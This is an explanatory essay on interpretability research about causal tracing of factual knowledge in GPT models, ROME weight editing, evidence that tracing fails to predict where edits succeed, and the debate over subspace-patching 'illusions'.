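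GPT-2 medium uses about 78% of the same important heads for IOI and for naming an object's colour, which extends the circuit to another task. That comparison used one search per task and matched whole heads, not connections. Matching heads don't necessarily do identical work. Franco and colleagues found that the same Name Mover Head can receive quite different signals on different IOI templates while still copying the name. The 78% overlap is therefore good evidence that the model reuses components, but it doesn't show how much of the computation is the same.

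## How causal tracing located facts in a language model

Wang and colleagues used patching to explain a behaviour, whereas Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to decide where to change a model. They traced facts such as the location of the Space Needle to a range of MLP layers, then rewrote the weights of one of those layers to change the model's answer.

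"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object, "Seattle". Causal tracing is a form of denoising in which the corrupted run uses the same prompt, with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens.

### Tracing one fact

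Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example using a prompt about the Space Needle in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J splits the prompt's subject into four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le".

1. In the clean run, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens when they enter the model. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
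3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one token, either in one layer or in a window of adjacent layers.

The tracing effect is the amount of probability that returns:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy subject, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noisy subject)

Meng and colleagues call this the indirect effect. Hase and colleagues also use a fractional version, normalised in the same way as the logit difference in ordinary patching:

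fractional tracing effect = tracing effect / (p clean − p noisy)

Suppose restoring a window of MLP layers at "le" raises the probability to 0.5 (an invented figure). The tracing effect is then 0.499, and the fractional effect is 0.499 / 0.922, or 0.54. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid like the patching plots for attention heads.

### A thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes correctly. For each prompt, they drew ten samples of noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

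They first restored the whole residual stream at one token and one layer. This worked well in the last layers at the final token, which is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer from there. It also worked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which is the first point where the model has seen the full name. The average effect there peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, almost half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the peak only 6.5 points.)

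To find out what produced this effect, they restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output generally had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect of restoring MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

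In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the MLP layers at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention layers did not produce this contrast. The early states therefore seem to work by giving the MLP layers a clean subject to process, and the later states already contain the result.

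The pattern was similar in GPT-2 medium and large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also had a more visible effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these two models.

Individual facts often depart from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For a question about which instrument a musician plays, restoring MLP layers within the name had no decisive effect, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt. The layer where the effect peaks also varies. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many whose effects peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods based on causal tracing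 usually target. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

### From the trace to the weights

The argument for editing these layers has four steps:

1. Restoring the state at the last subject token brings back the answer, so that state carries the fact.
2. Early states lose their effect when the MLP layers are frozen, so the MLP layers turn the subject's name into the fact.
3. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so what it adds about the Space Needle comes from its own weights. Those weights store the fact.
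4. To change the fact, rewrite those weights.

In Meng and colleagues' account, each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties of that subject. The properties accumulate over several layers, and attention in later layers copies them to the final token.

The first step does not hold by itself, because a state that carried only the subject's name would also restore "Seattle" if later layers could look up the city. The freezing test is the main evidence against this explanation for the higher layers. But it froze the MLP layers at only one token, so MLP layers at later tokens, or the attention layers that copy the information, could still do some of the retrieval. The third step draws a conclusion about weights from activations, but the tracing experiments never changed any weights.

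Meng and colleagues also conjecture that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, because earlier research had found that reordering transformer layers has little effect on a model's behaviour. If this is right, a trace that peaks at layer 15 is no reason to edit layer 15 rather than another middle layer.

### ROME and the check on averages

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues built a method for editing a model's weights called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the state at a token into a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a memory that returns the value Wk for the key k.

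To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers average the keys that the layer produces at the end of "Space Needle" in various contexts, which gives k\*. They then search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and change W so that k\* produces v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes how keys are distributed in Wikipedia text and is used to limit the disturbance to other stored facts. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the change to W is (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ. The edited layer then returns v\* for k\*, and its output for any key at right angles to k\* does not change.

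Meng and colleagues edited the 18th layer of GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from Counterfact, a dataset they introduced. After almost every edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. These are good results for an editing method but weaker evidence about where the model stores facts. The search for v\* accepts any layer output that makes the model answer "Paris", so a successful edit shows that the layer can supply the new answer, not that it held the old one.

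To check the choice of layer, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens and averaged the results over facts. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized best to paraphrases at the 18th layer, which is within the region that causal tracing had identified.

This agreement is between two averages, so it would also appear if the 18th layer were the best place to edit every fact, regardless of where each fact's trace peaked. Only a fact-by-fact comparison can show whether a trace helps to choose the layer. The best layer also depended on the editing method. Meng and colleagues used 50 facts to choose which single MLP layer of GPT-2 XL to fine-tune. They chose layer 1 for ordinary fine-tuning and layer 0 for a version that limits the size of the weight changes, both far below the traced region.

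They also edited attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the late attention effect. The model repeated the new fact on the original prompt but failed on paraphrases, which they take as evidence that the MLP layers store the fact. However, they made this edit by fine-tuning with a limit on the weight changes, and the same kind of fine-tuning on an MLP layer succeeded on only 48.7% of paraphrases. The editing method, rather than the location, may therefore have caused the failure.

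### Noise or a different subject

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they also corrupted the token after the subject, and when they matched the noise to the distribution of the model's embeddings. Much weaker noise reduced the answer's probability too little for them to measure the effect of restoration.

Zhang and Nanda made a larger change by replacing the subject with a different one instead of adding noise to it. They built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". In GPT-2 XL, they restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

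They suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and they looked for evidence of this in the IOI circuit. Adding noise to the second "John" cut the Name Movers' attention to "Mary" from 58% to 26%, while "John" received 21%. This is weak evidence on its own, because a circuit working normally might also divide its attention if the noise hid which name was repeated. Stronger evidence came from restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, which brought back the full logit difference when the researchers had swapped the names but only about half of it when they had added noise, so the noise must have disturbed something else that the Name Movers depend on.

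The two corruptions also remove different information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for a temple in Kyoto still leaves the model with a landmark, whereas strong noise can hide what kind of thing the subject is. Some of the effect of restoring a state after noise may therefore come from general information about the subject as well as the particular fact. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak under noise isn't real. They found the opposite pattern for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, where swapping numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did.

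### Windows and measures

Restoring several layers at once also makes the peak look stronger. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring those layers together. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, as in the original experiment, the joint effect peaked at 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15.

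An AND circuit would produce a joint effect larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may do something together that none can do alone, or that restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from entering between its layers. Either way, a peak in a window of ten layers is evidence about the group, not the layer at its centre. This fits Meng and colleagues' view that information accumulates over several layers, but it gives little guidance for choosing a single layer to edit.

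The choice of measure affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers at each token and summed the effects over all layers. The table shows the ratio of the last subject token's total to that of the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the subject and logit difference to measure the effect, patching the middle tokens of the name had more effect than patching the last one. These totals include the first few layers, where patching has a large effect in GPT-2 whatever the task, so they don't isolate the middle layers. They still show that much of the last subject token's prominence comes from measuring probability. Swapping subjects instead of adding noise made the last token more prominent but flattened the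 peak across layers, so a stricter method does not necessarily weaken every part of the localization.

### Three phrasings of one fact

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in language models. The paper uses three phrasings to trace the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
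| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Rephrasing also moved the peak for the Space Needle between layers 14 and 18. Benz and colleagues present these as examples and did not measure how often rephrasing moves the peak or by how much. They note that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, and that firm conclusions would need a thorough study.

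Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts are still informative because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL processes each token without seeing later ones, so in the clean run its activations at "Tower" are identical for both prompts in every layer. Benz and colleagues do not specify whether both traces peaked at that token. If they did, the difference between layers 16 and 20 cannot come from where the model recalled the fact while reading the name. It would have to come from the random noise or from how the model uses those activations when it processes the rest of the prompt.

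## Whether tracing results predict where edits succeed

Meng and colleagues reported "strong correlations" between causal tracing and the success of edits, but they compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared the two for each fact, though they had not set out to check the tracing result. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase recalled that the averages replicated well, but that about 20% of facts seemed to be stored in later MLP layers. That suggested an easy way to improve ROME by editing later layers for those facts and early layers for the rest. It didn't work, because early layers were still the better place to edit.

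Tracing effects and edit success can peak at the same layer on average even when tracing doesn't reliably predict the best layer to edit for each fact. Suppose tracing effects are strongest at an early layer for eight of ten facts and at a late layer for the other two, but editing the early layer works best for all ten. Both averages then peak at the early layer, but choosing where to edit each fact from its own tracing result would give the wrong layer for two of them.

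### The experiment

Hase and colleagues tested GPT-J on facts from Counterfact. They kept only the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, about a third of those they tried, because otherwise there would be no knowledge to locate. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers and took the largest fractional tracing effect at any token.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, the last of which is GPT-J's final layer. Layer 6 is ROME's default for this model, a choice based on averaged traces. In one example, the prompt says that the Autonomous University of Madrid is located in, and the edit should change the answer from "Spain" to "Sweden". They scored each edit in three ways:

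- The rewrite score is the rise in the probability of "Sweden" as a share of the largest possible rise, (p after − p before) / (1 − p before). An edit that takes the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89 / 0.99, or 0.90.
- The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt that keep the subject's name.
- The neighbourhood score checks similar subjects whose answer should stay the same, such as Ripollès, which is also in Spain. It is 1 − |p after − p before| / (0.5 + |p before − 0.5|), where the denominator is the largest change possible from that starting point. A score of 1 means the edit left the neighbour alone.

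They relied mainly on the rewrite score, because raising the probability of the new answer is ROME's main objective.

### What the traces predicted

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so tracing effect accounts for 1.7% of the variation in rewrite score between facts at that layer. Facts with larger tracing effects there were slightly harder to rewrite, the opposite of what one would expect. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

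Hase and colleagues compared the trace with the choice of layer using R², which measures how much better a predictor does than guessing the overall average. A predictor that does no better has an R² of 0. In an invented example, two edits at one layer score 1.0 and 0.9, and two at another score 0.2 and 0.1. Guessing the overall average, 0.55, for all four gives squared errors that add up to 0.65. Guessing each layer's own average, 0.95 or 0.15, reduces the total to 0.01. Knowing the layer removes 0.64 of the 0.65, so R² is 0.985, and the layer is said to explain 98.5% of the variance.

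| Predictor of ROME's rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The combined regression fits a separate line for each layer, so it would detect a link that existed only at some layers, but tracing added only 0.1 percentage points. With thousands of edits, that gain is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but far too small to help choose a layer.

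One weakness of this design is that it compares different facts at the same layer, whereas someone editing a model has one fact and must choose a layer. Some facts may be hard to rewrite at any layer, which would add variation in edit success that tracing results could not explain. The regressions include no term for this variation.

### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Inserting "Sweden" differs from tracing because the prompt has no added noise and the answer is false. Hase and colleagues therefore called the original problem error injection and devised four others that are more like tracing.

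| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Shared with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | ordinary | raise "Sweden" | neither prompt nor answer |
| Tracing reversal | ordinary | raise whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy | the same two answers, in the opposite direction |
| Fact erasure | ordinary | lower "Spain" | the true answer |
| Fact amplification | ordinary | raise "Spain" | the true answer and the direction |
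| Fact forcing | noisy subject | raise "Spain" | the prompt, the true answer and the direction |

Fact erasure was a natural problem to test because knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for removing it than for adding a new one. The erasure experiments used only the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 2%, so that there was something to erase. Fact amplification is possible because a model can give the right answer with a probability well below 1. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the closest match to tracing.

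They also tried three more editing methods. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers. The other two fine-tune the model with a limit on the weight changes, one in a single layer and the other in five adjacent layers. The five-layer methods can edit exactly the layers that tracing restores.

The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the edit layer explained, followed by the percentage points that tracing added.

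| Problem | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 | 6.7 + 0 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 + 0 | 92.5 + 0 | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 + 0 | 90.5 + 0.1 | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

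Tracing results were most clearly linked to edit success in fact forcing, as the design would predict, but only with fine-tuning. Tracing alone explained about 10% of the variance in edit success, most of which the edit layer also explained. It added 3.2 percentage points, about 9% of the variance the layer left unexplained. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3, a weak but real relationship. Hase and colleagues conclude that even in this case, an editor would do better to ignore the trace and always use an early-to-middle layer.

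"Does Localization Inform Editing?" attributes the link between tracing results and edit success in fact forcing to the noisy prompt, because fact amplification also raises the probability of the correct answer but shows a smaller effect. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since ROME and MEMIT gained less than one point on fact forcing.

Tracing added at most 0.3 points for fact erasure, the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that tracing finds where a fact is stored. Erasing a fact needs no new content, so the location of the old content should matter more than in any other editing problem.

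### Checks on the traces

A poor measure of location can also produce a correlation near zero, so Hase and colleagues varied the measure. ROME edits the output at the last subject token, so they used the tracing effect at that token instead of the maximum over all tokens. They found no positive correlation at any layer. Tracing windows of ten layers gave nearly the same results as windows of five. With the original, unscaled measures from Meng and colleagues, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.

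Another possibility is that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit will reach part of them. If so, tracing should better predict edit success for facts concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues tested the 74 facts for which at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak effect. For these, the edited layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 92.9%.

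They also replaced tracing with a form of zero ablation. Starting from the clean prompt, they set the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in five layers at a time and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The size of the drop also failed to predict edit success, so the problem isn't specific to denoising or to the random noise that causal tracing adds.

These checks don't rule out random error in the traces of individual facts, which would also pull a correlation towards zero. Benz and colleagues concluded from their reworded prompts that causal tracing may be unsuitable for localizing knowledge to a single layer. So a fact's location might matter for editing even if the traces measure it too poorly to show this. Even then, the traces would be no more useful for choosing which layer to edit.

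### Whether there was anything left to predict

A harder objection is that almost all of ROME's edits succeed at nearly every layer tested, so the scores within a layer barely differ, leaving little for any predictor to explain. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 therefore describes only small differences in scores.

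Because of the ceiling, most of the 0.947 comes from distinguishing the last layer from the other eight. Hase and colleagues report a root-mean-square prediction error of 0.315 for tracing alone and 0.073 for the edit layer alone. Tracing explains so little that 0.315 is nearly the standard deviation of the scores. If eight layers scored 0.98 and the ninth scored 0, the standard deviation would be 0.31, so ROME must have scored close to zero at the last layer.

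The failure of ROME edits at the final layer is weak evidence about where facts are stored. ROME changes what an MLP layer adds at the last subject token, and no attention head remains after the final layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. For ROME's rewrite score, the finding that success depends far more on the layer edited than on the tracing result therefore mostly shows that the final layer is a poor place to edit.

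The objection is weaker against the other results. In error injection with fine-tuning, the edit layer left about a quarter of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounted for only about 1% of that quarter. With MEMIT, the edit layer left almost a third unexplained, and the gain from tracing was not statistically significant.

These are shares of the variance, so even a large share would amount to little if the scores barely varied. For ROME, the overall score, which averages the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, did vary between facts edited at the same layer. Its typical error after accounting for the layer was 0.133, nearly twice the figure for the rewrite score. Adding the tracing results raised the explained variance from 62.0% to 62.9%, and at most layers the relationship between tracing and the overall score was somewhat negative.

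The same pattern holds for each of the other two scores. For ROME's paraphrase score, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For the neighbourhood score, layer and tracing together explained only 1.5%, so neither predictor explains much about why an edit spills over to similar subjects.

A second dataset, ZSRE, consists of questions rather than sentences to complete. ROME's rewrite scores varied more on it, with a typical error of 0.158 after accounting for the layer. The layer alone explained 79.5% of the variance, and tracing results alone explained 4.2%. Hase and colleagues don't report how much the two explain together on ZSRE, so some or all of the 4.2% may overlap with what the layer explains, but their plots for individual layers show a near-zero relationship between tracing results and rewrite scores.

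The GPT-2 XL results are weaker evidence against the objection that a ceiling explains the pattern. Hase and colleagues edited 14 of the model's 48 layers for error injection and fact forcing, and tracing added at most about 2 points. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to GPT-J, but a ceiling could produce a similar result in both models. The fine-tuning methods and the overall score are better evidence, and because of them the objection weakens the headline figures for ROME much more than it weakens the conclusion.

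The possible gain from any method of choosing a layer is also limited. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) edited every fact at every layer with a later version of ROME and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. In GPT-2 XL on Counterfact, rewrite accuracy was 100% with the best layer for each fact and 98.7% with the single layer, so choosing a layer for each fact could have gained at most 1.3 points.

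The potential gain from choosing a layer for each fact was larger on another dataset, WikiBio, where the best layer for each fact gave 89.0% and the fixed layer gave 82.6%. Choosing layers by causal tracing gave 68.9%. The 89.0% figure probably overstates what a real selection method could achieve, because picking the best of 48 results for each fact favours edits that did well by chance. The comparison with tracing also slightly favours the fixed layer, since Datta and colleagues chose that layer using the test facts.

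The best layer to edit also depends on how edits are scored. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit damages other knowledge about the subject by measuring how much it lowered the probability the model assigned to descriptions written by the original model. Later layers were generally better places to edit by this measure, whereas the other scores mostly favoured earlier ones. Adding this measure to the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best region slightly towards the middle.

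### What Hase and colleagues did not claim

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with helping to reveal the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They add that a fact-by-fact regression would be stronger evidence, because the comparison between tokens also rests on averages.

They interpret this to mean that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the answer. On this view, finding the first place need not help find the second. The 2024 paper *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* cites their result and so chooses a layer for Llama-3 by testing edits at each one.

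The distinction also affects researchers who edit a model to confirm a localization. Hase and colleagues list a dozen studies that did something like this, including Vig and colleagues' work on gender bias. A successful edit at the proposed location does not show that the location was necessary, that it was the best one, or that edits work better where the localization is stronger. Hase and colleagues ask whether such edits add any evidence at all. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) supports this doubt with a finding that edits to randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits to the localized ones.

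They also limit their conclusions to the conditions they tested. Both datasets consist of short English prompts about simple relations between a subject and an object, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. They tested no model larger than GPT-J, used only a few localization methods, and edited only MLP layers. They think interpretability will probably help improve editing at some point.

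Hase went further in the AXRP interview, saying that the work had probably disproved the simple idea that information is localized in a model. The regressions don't establish that, because tracing effects and edit success would also be uncorrelated if a fact were stored in a few layers but an edit elsewhere could override it.

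## Why an edit can work where the fact was not located

Causal tracing hardly predicted where edits would succeed, yet ROME edits worked at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried. These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the states that carry a fact during a run, the weights that store it, and the places where a change can alter the answer.

### Carrying, storing and controlling

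A state carries a fact if it varies with the fact, so that someone could in principle read the fact from it. Weights store a fact if the values they acquired in training enable the model to produce it. A place in the model controls the answer if some change there makes the model give a different answer. No two of these properties always occur together.

- **Carrying and storing.** Suppose a prompt states that the capital of an invented country is Orsk and then asks for that capital. The model's states carry the answer, but no weights store it. Conversely, the weights that store the Space Needle's location are still there when the model processes a sentence about Mozart, though no state need carry the location.
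- **Storing and controlling.** If someone adds a large constant to the logit for "Paris", the model will place the Space Needle in Paris, along with everything else. The constant controls the answer and stores nothing about the Space Needle. In the other direction, if two layers both store a fact and either is enough, as in the OR circuit, erasing it from one layer changes nothing.
- **Carrying and controlling.** In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on the layer's output. Two prompts can differ along those dimensions, which then carry information about the prompt, but no change confined to them can alter the answer.

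In these terms, causal tracing tests carrying and an edit tests control. Neither tests storage directly.

### Overriding what other layers add

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that other layers contribute, and they summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." ROME could then outweigh what a model accumulates over five or ten layers by changing one layer outside that range. In an invented example, five layers each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and an edit makes a sixth layer, before or after them, subtract 8. The total goes from 5 to −3 and the model answers "Paris", although the other five layers contribute as much as before.

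Hase and colleagues also see a difficulty with this hypothesis. Arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages the model because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had relied on nearly the opposite finding. Hase and colleagues left the hypothesis for others to test.

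The difficulty seems less serious for ROME, which searches for an output that works with all the later layers in place, rather than moving one layer's output to another. Even if layers are far from interchangeable, each can have some output that leads to "Paris". But any such output satisfies the search, so it is generous to say that a layer "could store" the fact.

Overriding explains how one layer can outweigh the rest, but not how a layer with no part in recalling a fact can respond specifically to the Space Needle.

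### Patching a single direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism. They studied subspace patching, which replaces an activation only along chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Researchers use it because a feature often corresponds to a direction that runs across many neurons. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

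patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a and b are the activations on the two prompts.

For the patch to change the answer, the activation's value along v must differ between the prompts, and changes along v must be able to affect the output. But v can get the first property from a disconnected direction, which varies with the prompt but has no effect on later computation, and the second from an unrelated dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

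Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant, and the layer adds 3 times the second coordinate to the logit difference. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and let v = (1, 1)/√2 be the diagonal direction. Then v·a is 0.71 and v·b is −0.71, so patching b with a's value along v adds 1.41 × v, which is (1, 1), to b and gives (0, 1).

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Added to the logit difference |
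|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 3 |

The prompts differ only in the first coordinate, but the patch writes half of that difference into the second, where it has an effect. Neither prompt produces the activation (0, 1). As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out, a patch that moves a dormant direction by definition puts the model in a state its inputs do not produce.

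### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the IOI circuit at MLP layer 8, where it should be easy to recognise. This layer lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which signal the position of the name to avoid, and the Name Movers, which use that signal, but Wang and colleagues had found that the layer itself contributes little.

They patched between sentences that differ only in which name comes first, aiming to make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". They found the direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They trained one direction in the hidden activation of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer, both at the final token, and tested them on sentences with new names and templates.

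The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference, followed by the share of patches after which the model chose the wrong name. A drop above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8%, 0.0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
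| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0%, 0.0% | 13.9%, 0.4% |

In the MLP layer, replacing one direction out of 3,072 had a large effect, while replacing all 3,072 at once slightly helped the model give the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that provably cannot influence the output also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, although nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so whatever the Name Movers' queries do not use counted as disconnected. It also closely matched the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

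When the MLP layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, a new search found a direction with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the success of a trained patch in the original layer is not evidence that the layer has learned anything about them.

Makelov and colleagues expect both dormant and disconnected directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that uses it. They expect dormant directions because the output matrix can write almost anything to the residual stream, given the right activation. The hidden activation also still varies with the feature along dimensions that the matrix cancels, so they expect disconnected directions too.

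### From patches to edits

The effect was stronger for facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed one known answer to another, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches often succeeded, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

They connect this to editing by comparing what a patch and a ROME edit each add to the layer's output. ROME adds a matrix of the form Λqᵀ to the weights W, where q plays the role of C⁻¹k\* in the earlier formula. For an activation x, the edited layer adds

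(q·x) Λ

which is a fixed vector scaled by how far x points along q. A patch along v adds Wv, also a fixed vector, scaled by the difference between the two prompts along v. The two interventions therefore have the same form. To match them more closely, Makelov and colleagues used a variant of the patch that subtracts (v·x)v from the activation and allows v to have any length. This is exactly equivalent to a rank-one edit that adds −(Wv)vᵀ to the weights.

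In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could choose v so that patching along it closely imitated ROME. When they removed the disconnected part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The imitation works only because it makes the layer respond to differences between subjects that its original weights cancelled. They also proved that, conversely, every patch along one direction has a rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. Although the edit applies to every token, using it instead of the patch made little difference to the model's answers.

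ROME could insert a fact at a layer that plays no part in recalling it, because the layer receives a state that identifies the subject and the edit adds a response to that state. This remains a possible mechanism, since the close match does not show that layers 20 to 35 play no part in recalling these facts. Those layers are above the 18th, where Meng and colleagues edited, so they are a natural place to look for edits that succeed away from the peak of the average trace.

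Makelov and colleagues use "illusion" for the mistaken conclusion that a layer stored a fact because an edit there succeeded. They do not call the edit itself an illusion, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights cancel, so a good representation will usually have a disconnected part. On this view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about the geometry of representations.

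They support this with a toy network from the original paper. For input x, its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that weights the first two units equally gives hidden values (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. Patching the third unit alone also gives 5, and Makelov and colleagues regard only that unit as the real route from input to output.

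Wu and colleagues applied the test for illusions to the third unit. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone gives 1.8. So the supposedly genuine direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

That number depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the loss disappears, although Wu and colleagues say it would grow. Their broader point still holds, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6 and does better than the genuine one. In this network, the test cannot distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. GPT-2's MLP layers have 768 outputs instead of one, so the test has more to distinguish there.

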